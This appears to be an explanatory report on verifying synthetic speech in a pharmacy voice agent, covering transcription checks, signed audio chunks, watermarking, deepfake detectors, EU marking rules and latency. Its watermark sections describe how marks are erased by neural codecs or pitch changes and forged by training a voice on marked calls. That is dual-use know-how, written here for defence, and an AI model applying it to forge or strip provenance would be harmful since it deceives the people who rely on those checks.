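Context should be less of a danger for a confirmation code than for a dose, because the words "your confirmation code is" don't make any digit more likely than another. If the voice says "take fifty tablets a day" where the text has "five", a recogniser that has learned how people usually talk about tablets might write "five". The pharmacy should also be careful with the lists of expected words that some recognisers accept as hints. A list can help with the names of medicines, but it probably also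 makes the recogniser more likely to write the expected name when the voice has said another.

One remedy is to transcribe the words without the surrounding speech. Qwen3-ASR missed 19 of the first TTS system's errors when it heard the full recording. When Luo and Wan gave it only the misread words, it caught 12 of them. The pharmacy could use the word timings from its TTS service to cut out the code or dose and transcribe that part alone. But recognisers can also fail on very short clips. In a similar test, another recogniser produced no text for 13 of 46 clips.

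### Using two recognisers, and testing them

A second recogniser helps, but the pharmacy has to decide what to do when the two disagree. Suppose that each recogniser wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good codes and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for accepting the code | Good codes rejected | Bad codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One recogniser must hear it | 5% | 10% |
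| Both must hear it | 9.75% | 1% |
| Either may hear it | 0.25% | 19% |

Borodin and colleagues used the last rule, with three recognisers, to avoid blaming a TTS system for a recogniser's mistake. For a code or a dose, requiring both is safer, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a wrong number. For the name of a medicine that recognisers often miss, the stricter rule might reject nearly every attempt, so a pharmacist-approved recording is better.

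Real recognisers don't make independent mistakes. With Luo and Wan's second TTS system, one recogniser hid 37 of the 51 errors, another hid 36, and 22 of the errors were hidden by both. Requiring both to write the correct form would have exposed 29 errors, compared with 14 or 15 for one recogniser alone, but would still have missed the other 22. Recognisers from the same family probably share more mistakes, which is another reason to follow Yu and Kang's advice to choose unrelated ones.

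The pharmacy can measure its own checker before relying on it. Staff could read a few hundred codes aloud and count how many the checker rejects, which would give its false-alarm rate on human speech. They could then collect synthetic recordings that a person has confirmed as correct, remove one digit from a copy of each, and count how many damaged copies the checker accepts. The test should include runs of zeros and telephone-quality sound, because the real calls have both. For practical purposes, this answers the objection that the checker is itself unchecked. The recogniser can be imperfect if the pharmacy knows how often it rejects correct codes and how often it accepts wrong ones.

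### When the receiver has no original text

All these comparisons require the original text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained programs to detect when Whisper had invented words, and scored them with F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best program that compared the transcript with a correct text scored 62.8 per cent, but the same approach scored only 37.7 per cent without the correct text. A different detector, which used Whisper's internal signals during transcription, scored 62.1 per cent without a correct text.

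Jasiński and colleagues' internal detector could help a receiver that gets only sound, such as the insurer's voice agent. But it detects words that the recogniser invented. If the pharmacy's voice clearly says "one zero zero zero seven" and the recogniser writes exactly that, the detector has nothing to detect, even though the code is wrong.

The pharmacy can instead build a test into the code, such as a seventh digit chosen so that all the digits add up to a multiple of ten. The digits of 100007 add up to 8, so the full code would be 1000072. If the voice says 1 instead of 7, the sum is 4, and the insurer's software can reject the code without knowing the right one. A dropped zero leaves the sum unchanged, but the code is then one digit short. This simple version would miss two swapped digits. Doses and medicine names have no such built-in test, so the insurer's agent would have to read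 them back and ask for confirmation.

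## How can a receiving module verify where the speech came from?

A check digit lets the insurer's agent reject a badly formed code, but an impostor can calculate one as easily as the pharmacy can. To verify the source, the agent needs something that only the pharmacy could have produced. Cryptography can provide this with little overhead while the audio stays in its original digital form. After the sound has crossed a phone line or a room, the receiver has to look for a signal hidden in the sound or judge from the sound itself how it was made, and both methods are much less reliable than cryptography.

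### Tags and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender calculates from a message and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to repeat the calculation on the message that arrived, then compares the two tags. If anyone has changed even one bit of the audio, the tags will almost certainly differ. HMAC-SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte tag, and someone without the key can do no better than guess among 2^256 possibilities. An ordinary checksum uses no key, so an attacker can alter the file and calculate a new checksum to match.

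The sender creates a digital signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't create one. Ed25519, a widely used method, produces 64-byte signatures.

The choice between a MAC and a signature depends on which programs an intruder might take over. If the pharmacy's TTS module and second model share a MAC key, an intruder who takes over the second model can produce tags that appear to come from the TTS module. With signatures, the second model needs only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. Signatures can also settle a dispute with an outsider such as the insurer, which MACs can't do because anyone who can check a tag could also have made it.

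### An authenticated chunk of audio

A tag on the samples alone proves that the TTS module once produced them, but not that they belong to this call. An attacker could save a chunk of the voice saying "seven" on Monday and insert it into a call on Tuesday, and its tag would still be valid. The sender therefore has to add fields that identify where each chunk belongs, and calculate the tag over both the fields and the audio.

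| Field | Example on the pharmacy line | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Session | A random number for this call | Replay of audio from another call |
| Sequence number | Chunk 57 | Reordering, repeating or removing chunks within the call |
| Hash of the source text | A 32-byte fingerprint of "Your confirmation code is 100007" | Comparing the audio with the wrong text |
| Voice and model version | Voice 3, model 2.1 | A change of voice or model that nobody notices |
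| Origin label | "Database, fixed sentence" | A false claim about who supplied the words |
| Tag | A MAC or signature over the audio and every field above | Alteration of any of them |

Together, these fields let the receiving module detect spliced audio. A chunk of cloned speech has no valid tag because the attacker doesn't have the key. A genuine chunk from another call has the wrong session number, and one from elsewhere in the same call has the wrong sequence number. If the attacker copies the right fields onto the wrong audio, the tag no longer matches.

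Besides verifying the tag, the receiver must know which session to expect and remember which sequence numbers it has already accepted. Otherwise, it will accept a replayed chunk. A gap in the numbers shows that a chunk is missing from the middle of a sentence, but a missing end leaves no gap, so the last chunk also needs an end marker that the tag covers. The end can also be missing for a harmless reason, such as a patient interrupting the voice after the third digit. The playback program could record the interruption in a signed note that identifies the last chunk it played.

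The round-trip check needs the original text. The second model can receive that text by any route and use the source text's hash to confirm that it is what the TTS module was given. But a plain hash doesn't keep the code secret, because anyone who knows the fixed sentence around it can try all million six-digit codes in about a second to find the one that matches. A keyed hash, which works like a MAC, prevents this. The tag also protects the origin label, which limits what the second model may do with the words.

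The extra data is small for uncompressed audio. With 24,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, 20 milliseconds of sound take up

24,000 × 0.02 × 2 = 960 bytes

so a 32-byte tag adds 3.3 per cent. Compression makes the same tag relatively larger. A compressed frame of 20 milliseconds might take only 60 bytes, and even the 10-byte tag that internet calls commonly use would add about 17 per cent.

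Sending every field with every chunk would add 92 bytes, more than the compressed frame itself: 16 for the session, 4 for the sequence number, 32 for the hash, 8 for the version and label, and 32 for the tag. The sender can instead put the fields that stay the same into one opening message per sentence. Each chunk's tag can still cover those fields because both sides already have them.

A single tag for a whole three-second sentence would add only 0.02 per cent to the size of the uncompressed audio. This works for the second model, which opens the recording later, but a talking-face generator would have to wait for the end of the sentence before it could verify the beginning.

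### Protecting the connection or the audio

Many companies already protect the connections between their programs with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. TLS encrypts the data and detects any changes made to it on the way. Normally only the server proves its identity, with a certificate. In mutual TLS both programs do, so a receiver can verify which program it is connected to.

Mutual TLS protects the data only until it arrives. If the pipeline stores its recordings in an archive, someone with access to the archive can change a recording before the second model opens it, and mutual TLS gives that model no way to detect the change. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes an M.I.T. network with the same weakness.

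Internet calls often use SRTP, which adds a tag to every packet of sound. The two ends of a connection hold the keys. However, a server in the middle of a call may have to decrypt the packets, for instance to record or mix the sound, and encrypt them again for the next connection. That server could alter them. SFrame, an internet standard from 2024, encrypts and tags each frame of media before it reaches any server, so a server can forward the frame without holding the key. If several participants share one SFrame key, though, any of them can produce frames in another's name.

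For stored files, an industry coalition called C2PA has defined a signed manifest that contains a hash of the file and statements about who made it, with which tool and from which earlier files. The signer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the signer's certificate. The manifest stays useful for years, but anyone can remove it, so a recording without one might be a forgery or a genuine file that lost its manifest in an old program.

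| Protection | What it covers | Who can produce valid data | What is left to check in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The connection between two programs | The two programs | Nothing |
| SRTP | Packets on one stretch of a call | Both ends of that stretch | Nothing, in ordinary use |
| SFrame | Each frame, across servers | Every participant with the key | The tags, if the archive keeps the protected frames and the key |
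| C2PA manifest | A file and its stated history | The signer | The signature, if the manifest is still attached |

On the pharmacy line, mutual TLS is a sensible minimum between live modules. The recording also needs its own signature because the second model opens it later. A full C2PA manifest is worth adding mainly when the file will leave the company. Inside the company, a signature over the recording and its fields serves the same purpose and is simpler.

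A valid tag also proves different things depending on where it was added. If the pharmacy buys speech from an outside service that returns plain audio, the pharmacy's own program has to add the tag on arrival, and the tag covers only what happens after that. An intruder who controls the program that holds the signing key can give forged speech a valid signature. Keeping the key in a separate signing service limits the damage, because the intruder can request signatures during the break-in but can't copy the key and use it afterward.

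### When the bytes change

A tag protects the exact bytes of a recording. If a program converts the recording to MP3, lowers its sample rate or turns up its volume, the words stay the same but nearly every byte changes. The tag then no longer verifies, and the receiver cannot tell whether the cause was a harmless change or an attack.

Inside one company, the converting program can simply verify the old tag, convert the audio and add a new tag. But that program needs a key and the receiver has to trust it, so a pipeline with five conversions has five more programs that could forge the speech. Signing the original and keeping it next to the converted copy avoids this but takes more storage.

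That remedy isn't available on an ordinary phone line, because a separate tag never reaches the insurer. The tag is also lost when a loudspeaker plays the speech into a room. The proof of origin has to be part of the sound to survive these steps.

### A mark inside the sound

An audio watermark is a faint signal that a program mixes into speech so that a detector can find it later. AudioSeal, one of the best known, comes from San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. It consists of two neural networks that its developers trained together. The first, the generator, takes the speech s and calculates a second waveform δ of the same length. The marked speech is simply the sum:

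marked speech = s + δ

The second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each sample of the audio. To decide whether a whole clip is watermarked, it averages these estimates and compares the result with a threshold.

During training, the developers penalised the generator for any added signal δ that a listener might notice. They relied on auditory masking, the ear's failure to hear a quiet sound that occurs at the same time and pitch as a louder one. They also damaged the marked speech with filters, noise, echo and compression before the detector received it, so that the generator and detector would learn a signal that survives such damage. To teach the detector to find where a mark begins and ends, they replaced random stretches of the marked speech with the original, silence or other audio.

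That last ability is useful on the pharmacy line. If someone splices two seconds of an unmarked cloned voice into a recording, the detector's estimates should fall for exactly those two seconds. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message. In the developers' tests, this was enough to identify which of 1,000 models had generated a clip, with almost perfect accuracy.

Sixteen bits are very few by cryptographic standards, and the receiver may not recover all of them. *CallShield* (2026), a system for authenticating callers in live audio, also uses a 16-bit watermark. Most individual bits survived its simulated channel distortions, but recovering the whole message remained difficult, partly because every bit has to be correct. If each bit has a 98 per cent chance of arriving correctly and the errors are independent, all 16 arrive correctly only 72 per cent of the time. A stronger watermark helps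 but makes audible artefacts more likely.

Accepting a partial match creates a different risk, that unmarked speech will pass as marked. *Efficient Speech Watermarking for Speech Synthesis via Progressive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 synthetic clips of one to two seconds, in which the detector counted a clip as marked if at least 7 of 8 bits matched. The average F1 score across several kinds of damage was 99.6 per cent. But if unmarked speech produced random bits, 9 of the 256 possible patterns would pass, a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips, F1 could then not exceed 98.3 per cent. So either the detector's output on unmarked speech isn't random or the test contained relatively few unmarked clips. In the second case, the score would be weak evidence about false alarms.

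### How easily the mark comes off

Ordinary compression does little harm to most watermarks, but newer methods of processing speech can erase them. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested five watermarks on 200 five-second clips, using 28 kinds of processing. For three of the watermarks, the table shows the share of marked clips that the detectors still found after processing, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

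| Processing | AudioSeal | Timbre | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus compression | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, a general neural codec | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| Change of speed | 15% | 27% | 0% |
| Change of pitch | 4% | 17% | 0% |
| SpeechTokenizer, a neural speech codec | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| FACodec, a neural speech codec | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Slight noise, then a neural denoiser | 4% | 4% | 0% |

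A neural codec, the kind of model that produces acoustic tokens, keeps what matters to a listener and drops the rest, including a watermark designed to be inaudible. Both speech codecs in the table removed the AudioSeal watermark, and using them to do so required no knowledge of how AudioSeal works. A recogniser made only about one more error per hundred characters on the rebuilt speech than it had before.

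A pipeline can remove a speech watermark even when nobody is attacking it. Some modules exchange speech as acoustic tokens, and this can erase the watermark. Voice conversion can too. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) ran watermarked speech through five voice converters, and the detectors then recovered only about half the bits correctly, no better than guessing. A system that passes TTS speech through a converter therefore has to add its watermark afterwards.

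Wen and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, trying 22 types of removal on nine watermarks. Changing the pitch defeated all nine while leaving the sound quality high.

A more recent approach puts the mark into the tokens as the TTS model chooses them. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, describe one called Redwing. A secret key assigns a plus or a minus to each moment of speech. At a plus, the model slightly favours tokens with high scores, and at a minus those with low scores. The detector turns the received audio back into tokens and tests whether their scores follow the key:

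Z = sum of (sign × score) / √(sum of score²)

For unmarked speech, Z varies around zero. For marked speech, Z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a clip four times as long gives a Z about twice as large.

Some tokens change each time a codec rebuilds the sound, which can damage a watermark carried in them. Lee and colleagues counted which tokens replaced which in 20 hours of speech and gave similar scores to tokens that often replace each other, so that a substitution does little damage to the watermark. After eight passes through a codec called Mimi, the detector still found the Redwing watermark in 80.7 per cent of answers from a spoken-dialogue model. It found an older token watermark in only 8.3 per cent, and AudioSeal was almost undetectable after a single pass. Redwing also worked on two TTS models, with 84.7 and 99.8 per cent detection after eight passes through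 each model's own codec.

Redwing's weaknesses are the opposite of AudioSeal's. Its mark survives neural codecs and pitch changes, but cropping the clip or changing its speed removes most of it. The pharmacy would have to test for the mark before cutting out the digits for separate transcription. Short clips are also a problem. Of the 116 marked answers that the detector missed after eight Mimi passes, 72 lasted four seconds or less, about the time the voice needs to read out a confirmation code. Adding the mark requires changing how the TTS model picks its tokens, so a customer of a speech service would depend on the provider to do it.

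Phone lines fall between these cases. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), a design for smartphone calls, detected 93 per cent of marked clips in clean conditions with 1 per cent false alarms, and MP3 compression and noise hardly changed this. Filters that removed low frequencies had a much larger effect. Band-pass filtering, which keeps only a middle range of frequencies, reduced the area under the curve (AUC) from 1.00 to 0.76, and high-pass filtering reduced it to 0.54. AUC is the chance that a marked clip scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it acts as a band-pass filter. Heavy compression by call software also weakened the mark. The pharmacy would need to test a watermark on real calls to the insurer before relying on it.

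### How easily the mark goes on

When a receiver uses a watermark as proof of origin, forgery is a bigger problem than removal. An attacker who can add the watermark to false speech can get the receiver to accept it, whereas removing the watermark makes the receiver reject genuine speech or fall back on another check.

*VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines removal as a small change to marked audio that makes the detector's score as low as possible, and forgery as a small change to unmarked audio that makes it as high as possible. In both cases the audio must still sound about the same. The benchmark includes forgeries by an attacker who knows the watermark's internal workings, with 200 unmarked clips per watermark. The published scores combine forgery with removal, so they don't show how often forgery alone succeeds.

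The benchmark is more informative about a receiver that doesn't know which watermark to expect, as the insurer might not. Sedaghati and colleagues built a general detector and tested it on three watermarks it hadn't been trained on. Its AUC was about 0.63 on undamaged clips and about 0.54 after ordinary distortions such as noise, compression and changes in speed. General detection is therefore close to useless at present, so the pharmacy and the insurer would have to agree on one watermarking scheme.

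Even with a known scheme, a detection can be false. When Lee and colleagues passed unmarked speech through EnCodec eight times, AudioSeal's detector flagged 75.3 per cent of it as marked. They had set the threshold to give at most 1 per cent false alarms on unprocessed speech and kept it fixed, as a working system would. O'Reilly and colleagues had set a new threshold for each kind of processing, which is a fair way to compare watermarks but hides the rise in false alarms. An attacker could exploit that rise without knowing anything about AudioSeal. Lee and colleagues warn that a detection alone does not prove where speech came from.

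An attacker can also forge a mark in easier ways than calculating one. AudioSeal's code is public, so anyone can add an AudioSeal watermark to any voice. A secret message would help only until the attacker obtained one marked recording and read the message from it. A watermark with a secret key, such as Redwing, prevents this, but an attacker could still train a TTS model on marked speech. When Wen and colleagues did this with the Timbre watermark, the new speech from their models contained the same watermark, with about 100 per cent of its bits correct. They count this as a strength because it exposes people who copy a voice without permission. It would be a serious weakness for the pharmacy, because someone could record enough of its marked calls, train a voice on them and produce new sentences with the pharmacy's own mark.

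Finally, a watermark isn't tied to the words. An attacker with a genuine recording of "one, zero, zero, zero, zero, seven" can cut and rearrange it to say "seven, zero, zero, zero, zero, one". AudioSeal would find its mark in nearly every sample of the result, because the pharmacy's module spoke every digit. Authenticated chunks prevent this with session and sequence numbers. The watermark's 16-bit message has little room for these, though it could at least hold a short code that changes with each call.

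### Recognising its own voice through a microphone

Watermarks are better suited to a device that needs to ignore its own loudspeaker, but playing speech into a room and recording it again damages most of them. In Wen and colleagues' tests, only WavMark and Timbre remained readable half a metre from the loudspeaker, and at 2.5 and 5 metres most schemes did little better than chance. That part of the study used only five clips per scheme, so the ranking is uncertain.

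In 2019, Amazon developed a watermark for audio that crosses a room to a microphone. Echoes, background noise and an unknown delay make it hard to compare the microphone's signal with a stored copy of the watermark. Amazon Science's *Audio watermarking algorithm is first to solve "second-screen problem" in real time* describes a detector that instead compares one part of the received sound with another. This works because the watermark repeats the same short pattern of noise several times in a row. All the repetitions cross the same room, so they suffer similar distortion and still resemble each other.

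A steady drumbeat also repeats and could be mistaken for the mark, so the designers flip some blocks of the pattern upside down according to a secret sequence of ones and zeros. The detector uses the sequence to flip them back before comparing them. With about two seconds of marked audio, detection was almost perfect even when the microphone was more than 20 feet (about six metres) from the loudspeaker. According to *Audio Watermarking Over the Air With Modulated Self-correlation* (2019), the paper behind the announcement, the detector does not need to be synchronised with the program that adds the mark.

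In an announcement, Amazon Science suggested marking everything that Alexa plays. The marks could help devices filter out echoes more effectively and stop Alexa from waking when an advertisement mentions its name. The second use still posed technical problems, and the announcement doesn't say that Amazon deployed either. Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting*, an undated page for developers, advises against saying "Alexa" in advertisements that will run on an Alexa device, because there is no reliable way to stop the device from waking itself.

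Such a watermark could have blocked much of the attack in which Esposito and colleagues made an Echo obey commands from its own loudspeaker. The device would add the watermark last, just before playback, and ignore any command that contained it. An attacker would gain nothing by forging the watermark, because the device would ignore the forged command too. Removing it would be hard, because the attacker supplies the audio before the device marks it and cannot process it afterwards. A more serious limit is that the detector needs two seconds of audio, and a wake word is much shorter. The device could start listening and then refuse to act once it found the watermark.

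### Detecting synthetic speech without a mark

A synthetic-speech detector looks for traces that a TTS module leaves unintentionally. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the speech, which makes it attractive for calls from strangers.

Baroudi and colleagues tested AASIST, a standard detector, on the voice-cloning systems whose hallucinations they had measured. They used the released version, trained on a 2019 collection, without retraining it. For each type of speech and each system, they ran it on 100 cloned clips and the 100 genuine recordings of the same words. The table shows the results for the two versions of Qwen3-TTS.

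| Type of speech | Genuine recordings flagged as synthetic | Clones flagged, ICL version | Clones flagged, X-Vector version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 17% | 13% | 1% |
| Acted dialogue | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| Air-traffic radio | 99% | 92% | 87% |
| Read speech | 19% | 39% | 6% |

A detector is useful only if it flags clones more often than genuine speech. AASIST did so in one of these eight comparisons, for ICL clones of read speech. It flagged 99 per cent of the genuine air-traffic radio recordings. Baroudi and colleagues attribute this to the noisy, narrow radio channel, which sounds very different from the clean speech in the 2019 training data. The detector seems to have classified unfamiliar audio as synthetic.

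The same detector did better on XTTS-v2, an older system, catching between 86 and 91 per cent of its clones in all four types of speech. A detector with newer training data might do much better on Qwen3-TTS. But a company that downloads a well-known detector today could get similarly poor results, and would find out only by testing the detector on its own calls.

Watermarks can make synthetic-speech detectors less accurate. In *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added various watermarks to standard test collections and found that detectors made more errors as the proportion of watermarked speech increased. They propose a training method that helps detectors adapt. A pharmacy that watermarks its synthetic speech and runs a detector on the same audio should therefore test the two together.

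For an internal receiver, a bigger problem is that the pharmacy's genuine speech is also synthetic. Even a perfect detector would flag both the pharmacy's voice and an attacker's clone of it, so the second model couldn't use the result to tell them apart. Such a detector belongs at the caller's end of the line, where the pharmacy expects a human voice, although some callers legitimately use speech synthesis because they can't speak.

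### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, including TTS systems, to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, or to uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations.

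Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 changed several of the Act's other dates, so a provider whose system was already on the market should check whether the amended text allows extra time.

The required mark indicates that a machine made the speech, but it doesn't have to identify whose machine. An attacker who uses a commercial TTS service will also produce speech with a lawful mark, so the second model can't take the mark as proof that the audio came from the pharmacy's module. An attacker with an openly available model may leave the mark out, so its absence doesn't prove that a person spoke.

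The marks can still help receivers that only need to separate machine speech from human speech. A team that trains a recogniser on archived calls could leave out the automated agent's turns or check them more strictly. A summariser could use the marks to avoid attributing the agent's words to the customer. An attacker would gain little by forging a mark in either case, but both uses depend on the mark surviving the archive's compression.

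### Authentic speech can still be wrong

Like a checksum, even the strongest of these methods can't reveal a digit that the TTS module dropped. If the voice skips a zero in a six-digit number, every signature is still valid and the hash still correctly identifies the original text, even though the audio contains only five digits.

A signature can make such an error harder to challenge, since staff may take a signed recording as proof of what the patient should have heard. But it also helps them find the cause. If the signed audio contains five digits, the fault arose in the TTS module or before it, so staff don't need to look for it in the archive or the second model.

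## What do the checks cost in delay, and when is the cost worth paying?

The pharmacy can verify a tag or signature during a call without the patient noticing. Transcribing the speech to look for a missing digit takes longer, because the recogniser needs most of a phrase before it can identify the words. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on who is waiting and how much harm a wrong phrase could do.

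### How long callers already wait

People answer each other quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages and found that the average gap between speakers in each was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives that mean as 208 milliseconds after yes-or-no questions, with averages ranging from 7 milliseconds for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers.

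*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews evidence that listeners take a silence of about 600 milliseconds or more as a sign of an unwelcome answer. In one of its examples, a man on the telephone asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds and answers himself, "Probably not." A patient who asks whether a medicine is ready could likewise take the silence during a slow check to mean that it isn't.

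Voice systems are much slower than people. Braun timed his own cascaded system in three sessions (*Voice-Light*, 2026). Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues played recorded lines to three agents that negotiate freight rates, and measured when the answer became audible at the listener's end (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, 2026). The table shows times for Braun's system, the Salesforce tutorial's system and one of the freight agents, which was built with the LiveKit framework. The times are medians, except for the tutorial's, which come from a single pipeline test. Some stages overlap, so their times don't always add up to the total.

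| Stage | Braun | Qiu and colleagues | Popoca Moran and colleagues, LiveKit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the caller has finished | 502 ms | Not included | 578 ms, or 2,501 ms when unsure |
| First words from the language model | 336 ms | 296 ms | 680 ms |
| Completing the first sentence | Not reported | 143 ms | Not reported |
| First sound from the TTS module | 444 ms | 316 ms | Not reported |
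| Carrying the sound both ways | Not included | Not included | 637 ms |
| Total | 758 ms | 755 ms | 2,110 ms, or 3,231 ms with a tool call |

The totals differ largely because they cover different parts of the wait. The tutorial's 755 milliseconds is the sum of three stages and leaves out speech recognition and the silence that marks the end of the caller's turn. Braun stopped timing when the sound left his server. The three freight agents took between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, measured at the listener's end but without the telephone network. LiveKit's own latency figure was 22 per cent lower than the wait that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured.

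A check can therefore take longer than 200 milliseconds, but it adds to an already long wait. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite research in which delays beyond four seconds worsened people's experience of talking to a virtual agent. The slowest 5 per cent of their own agents' responses already took longer than that. Each tool call added about a second, so a half-second check would add about half the delay of looking something up.

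### How long each check takes

Computing a MAC takes almost no time. *An Open-Source Framework to Emulate Delay and Disruption Tolerant Networks* (2026), which concerns links to the International Space Station, reports 0.03 milliseconds to encrypt and authenticate a 1,024-byte message, after a one-time set-up of about 13 milliseconds. A message of that size holds slightly more than 20 milliseconds of uncompressed speech, so computing the MAC would take well under one per cent of the speech's playing time.

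Signatures can be slower than MACs. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes why a power-grid standard replaced RSA signatures, an older type, with MACs. Verifying one signature took several milliseconds, but new measurements could arrive every quarter of a millisecond. Speech is less demanding, particularly if the pharmacy signs each sentence instead of each chunk.

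Checking the text before the TTS module speaks it is also quick. The guard model in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), built for text agents, took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. A guard at this point can stop forbidden content, and ordinary code can compare the confirmation code with the database even faster, but neither can catch a digit that the TTS module later drops from the speech.

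Classifiers that work on the audio itself vary more in delay. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) classifies speech as harmful or harmless in under 100 milliseconds. The speaker check in *Target Speaker Identification* (2026) needs two half-second pieces of audio and has a delay of about a second. Delay also depends on hardware. A fake-speech detector in *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) took 3.4 to 4.2 seconds to process five seconds of audio on one core of an ordinary processor. In *From Spectrograms to Shallow Speech SSL* (2026), a detector for faked video and sound took about 50 milliseconds to process a 19-second clip on a data-centre graphics processor. These are different models, so the hardware doesn't explain the whole gap, but a check that is fast on a server may be too slow on a patient's own device.

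Transcription takes longest because the recogniser has to wait for more sound before it finalises a word. *Uni-Stream* (2026) cut this delay from 1.68 to 0.66 seconds by processing the sound in smaller steps, though the recogniser made somewhat more errors on difficult recordings. The wait can be shorter for synthetic speech than for a live caller, because a TTS module that works ten times faster than real time can supply 0.66 seconds of sound in 0.066 seconds.

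A recogniser that processes the whole phrase at once adds its computing time after the phrase ends. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) reports that a large Whisper model and a language model together took about 0.8 seconds to transcribe a 3.5-second question and begin the answer. Nine out of ten questions took no longer than that. Transcription alone must take less, but a large recogniser could still add a good part of a second.

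### Holding back one phrase

Suppose the pharmacy's TTS module produces its first sound 0.1 seconds after it receives the text and finishes a two-second phrase after 0.4 seconds. A recogniser then needs 0.2 seconds to transcribe it. Without a check, the patient hears the first sound at 0.1 seconds. If the system holds the phrase back until it has checked the words, the first sound comes at

0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 seconds

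so the check adds half a second.

These speeds are assumptions, but the synthesis time is realistic. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) reports that its own model takes 9.6 milliseconds to produce each 80 milliseconds of speech, and that Qwen3-TTS takes 20.3. A two-second phrase has 25 such pieces, so it would take between 0.24 and 0.51 seconds to produce. The transcription time is more optimistic. If the recogniser took 0.8 seconds, the patient would hear nothing for the first 1.2 seconds.

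Only the first phrase has to cause this delay. It plays for two seconds, and synthesising and checking the next phrase takes 0.6 seconds. If the language model has already written the text, the system could make three attempts in 1.8 seconds without leaving a gap.

*SentGuard* (2026) calculates the same effect for written answers. Its guard model takes 36 milliseconds per check, and an average answer has 16 chunks. If the language model stops for every check, the answer takes 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. If the guard checks each chunk while the language model writes the next, only the last check adds time (36 milliseconds), provided that writing a chunk takes longer than checking it. Speech usually meets this condition easily because playback is slow.

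The pharmacy can therefore hide the delay by playing a recording that staff have already approved, such as "Thank you, I've found your order", before the code, while the system checks the next phrase. Voice systems already use this method to cover slow tool calls. *X-Talk* (2025) inserts "Let me check this for you...", and OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) offers developers similar short openings. The method works less well for a patient who asks several quick questions, because the repeated opening would soon become irritating.

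Some of the check could also run before the system is sure that the patient has finished speaking. Braun's system prepares a reply during the pause and keeps the audio private until the final transcript confirms the request. In 13 turns he fully traced, the median wait was 667 milliseconds when the system could use its prepared reply and 1,513 when it couldn't. Easier turns probably account for some of that difference. His system doesn't check whether the voice spoke the reply correctly, but a word check could run on the same private audio.

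No published study appears to have run the same voice pipeline with and without a check on its own speech, so the half-second in this example is calculated rather than measured. In a real system, network delays or a busy recogniser might make the delay longer.

### Before, during or after playback

The system can also start playing the phrase immediately and stop if the check fails, or leave the check until after the call. With the same assumed speeds:

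| When the check runs | First sound | Result of the check | Detected faults that the patient still hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | None |
| During playback, with a cut-off | 0.1 s | 0.6 s | Those in the first half-second, or slightly later |
| Afterwards, on the recording | 0.1 s | Minutes or hours later | All of them |

Checking before release still lets through any fault that the recogniser misses, and the delay itself can do harm if the patient hangs up.

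A cut-off can stop some errors before the patient hears them, because the TTS module finishes generating a phrase well before playback ends. When the check's result arrives at 0.6 seconds, the patient has heard only half a second of the phrase. The system can therefore stop the voice before it drops a zero at the end, but if the phrase begins "Fifty tablets" where the text has "Five tablets", the patient may already have heard the wrong number. If the module generated speech no faster than it played, the result would arrive after the phrase had ended, too late for the cut-off to help.

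Stopping also takes time. When a caller interrupts, Braun's system fades out at most 100 milliseconds of speech that it has already sent. The animated characters in *Runway Characters* (2026) take longer, because several short pieces of video with speech are already on their way. In 11 interruptions, the last speaking frame reached the server a median of 0.78 seconds after the signal to stop.

The same software takes 493 milliseconds to turn the first audio into the first speaking frame. In the pharmacy example, that frame would be ready at about 0.59 seconds and the check result at 0.6 seconds. A system with a talking face could therefore animate the speech during the check, then hold the finished frames for about 0.01 seconds. This avoids nearly all of the extra delay, but the system must be able to discard the frames if the check fails.

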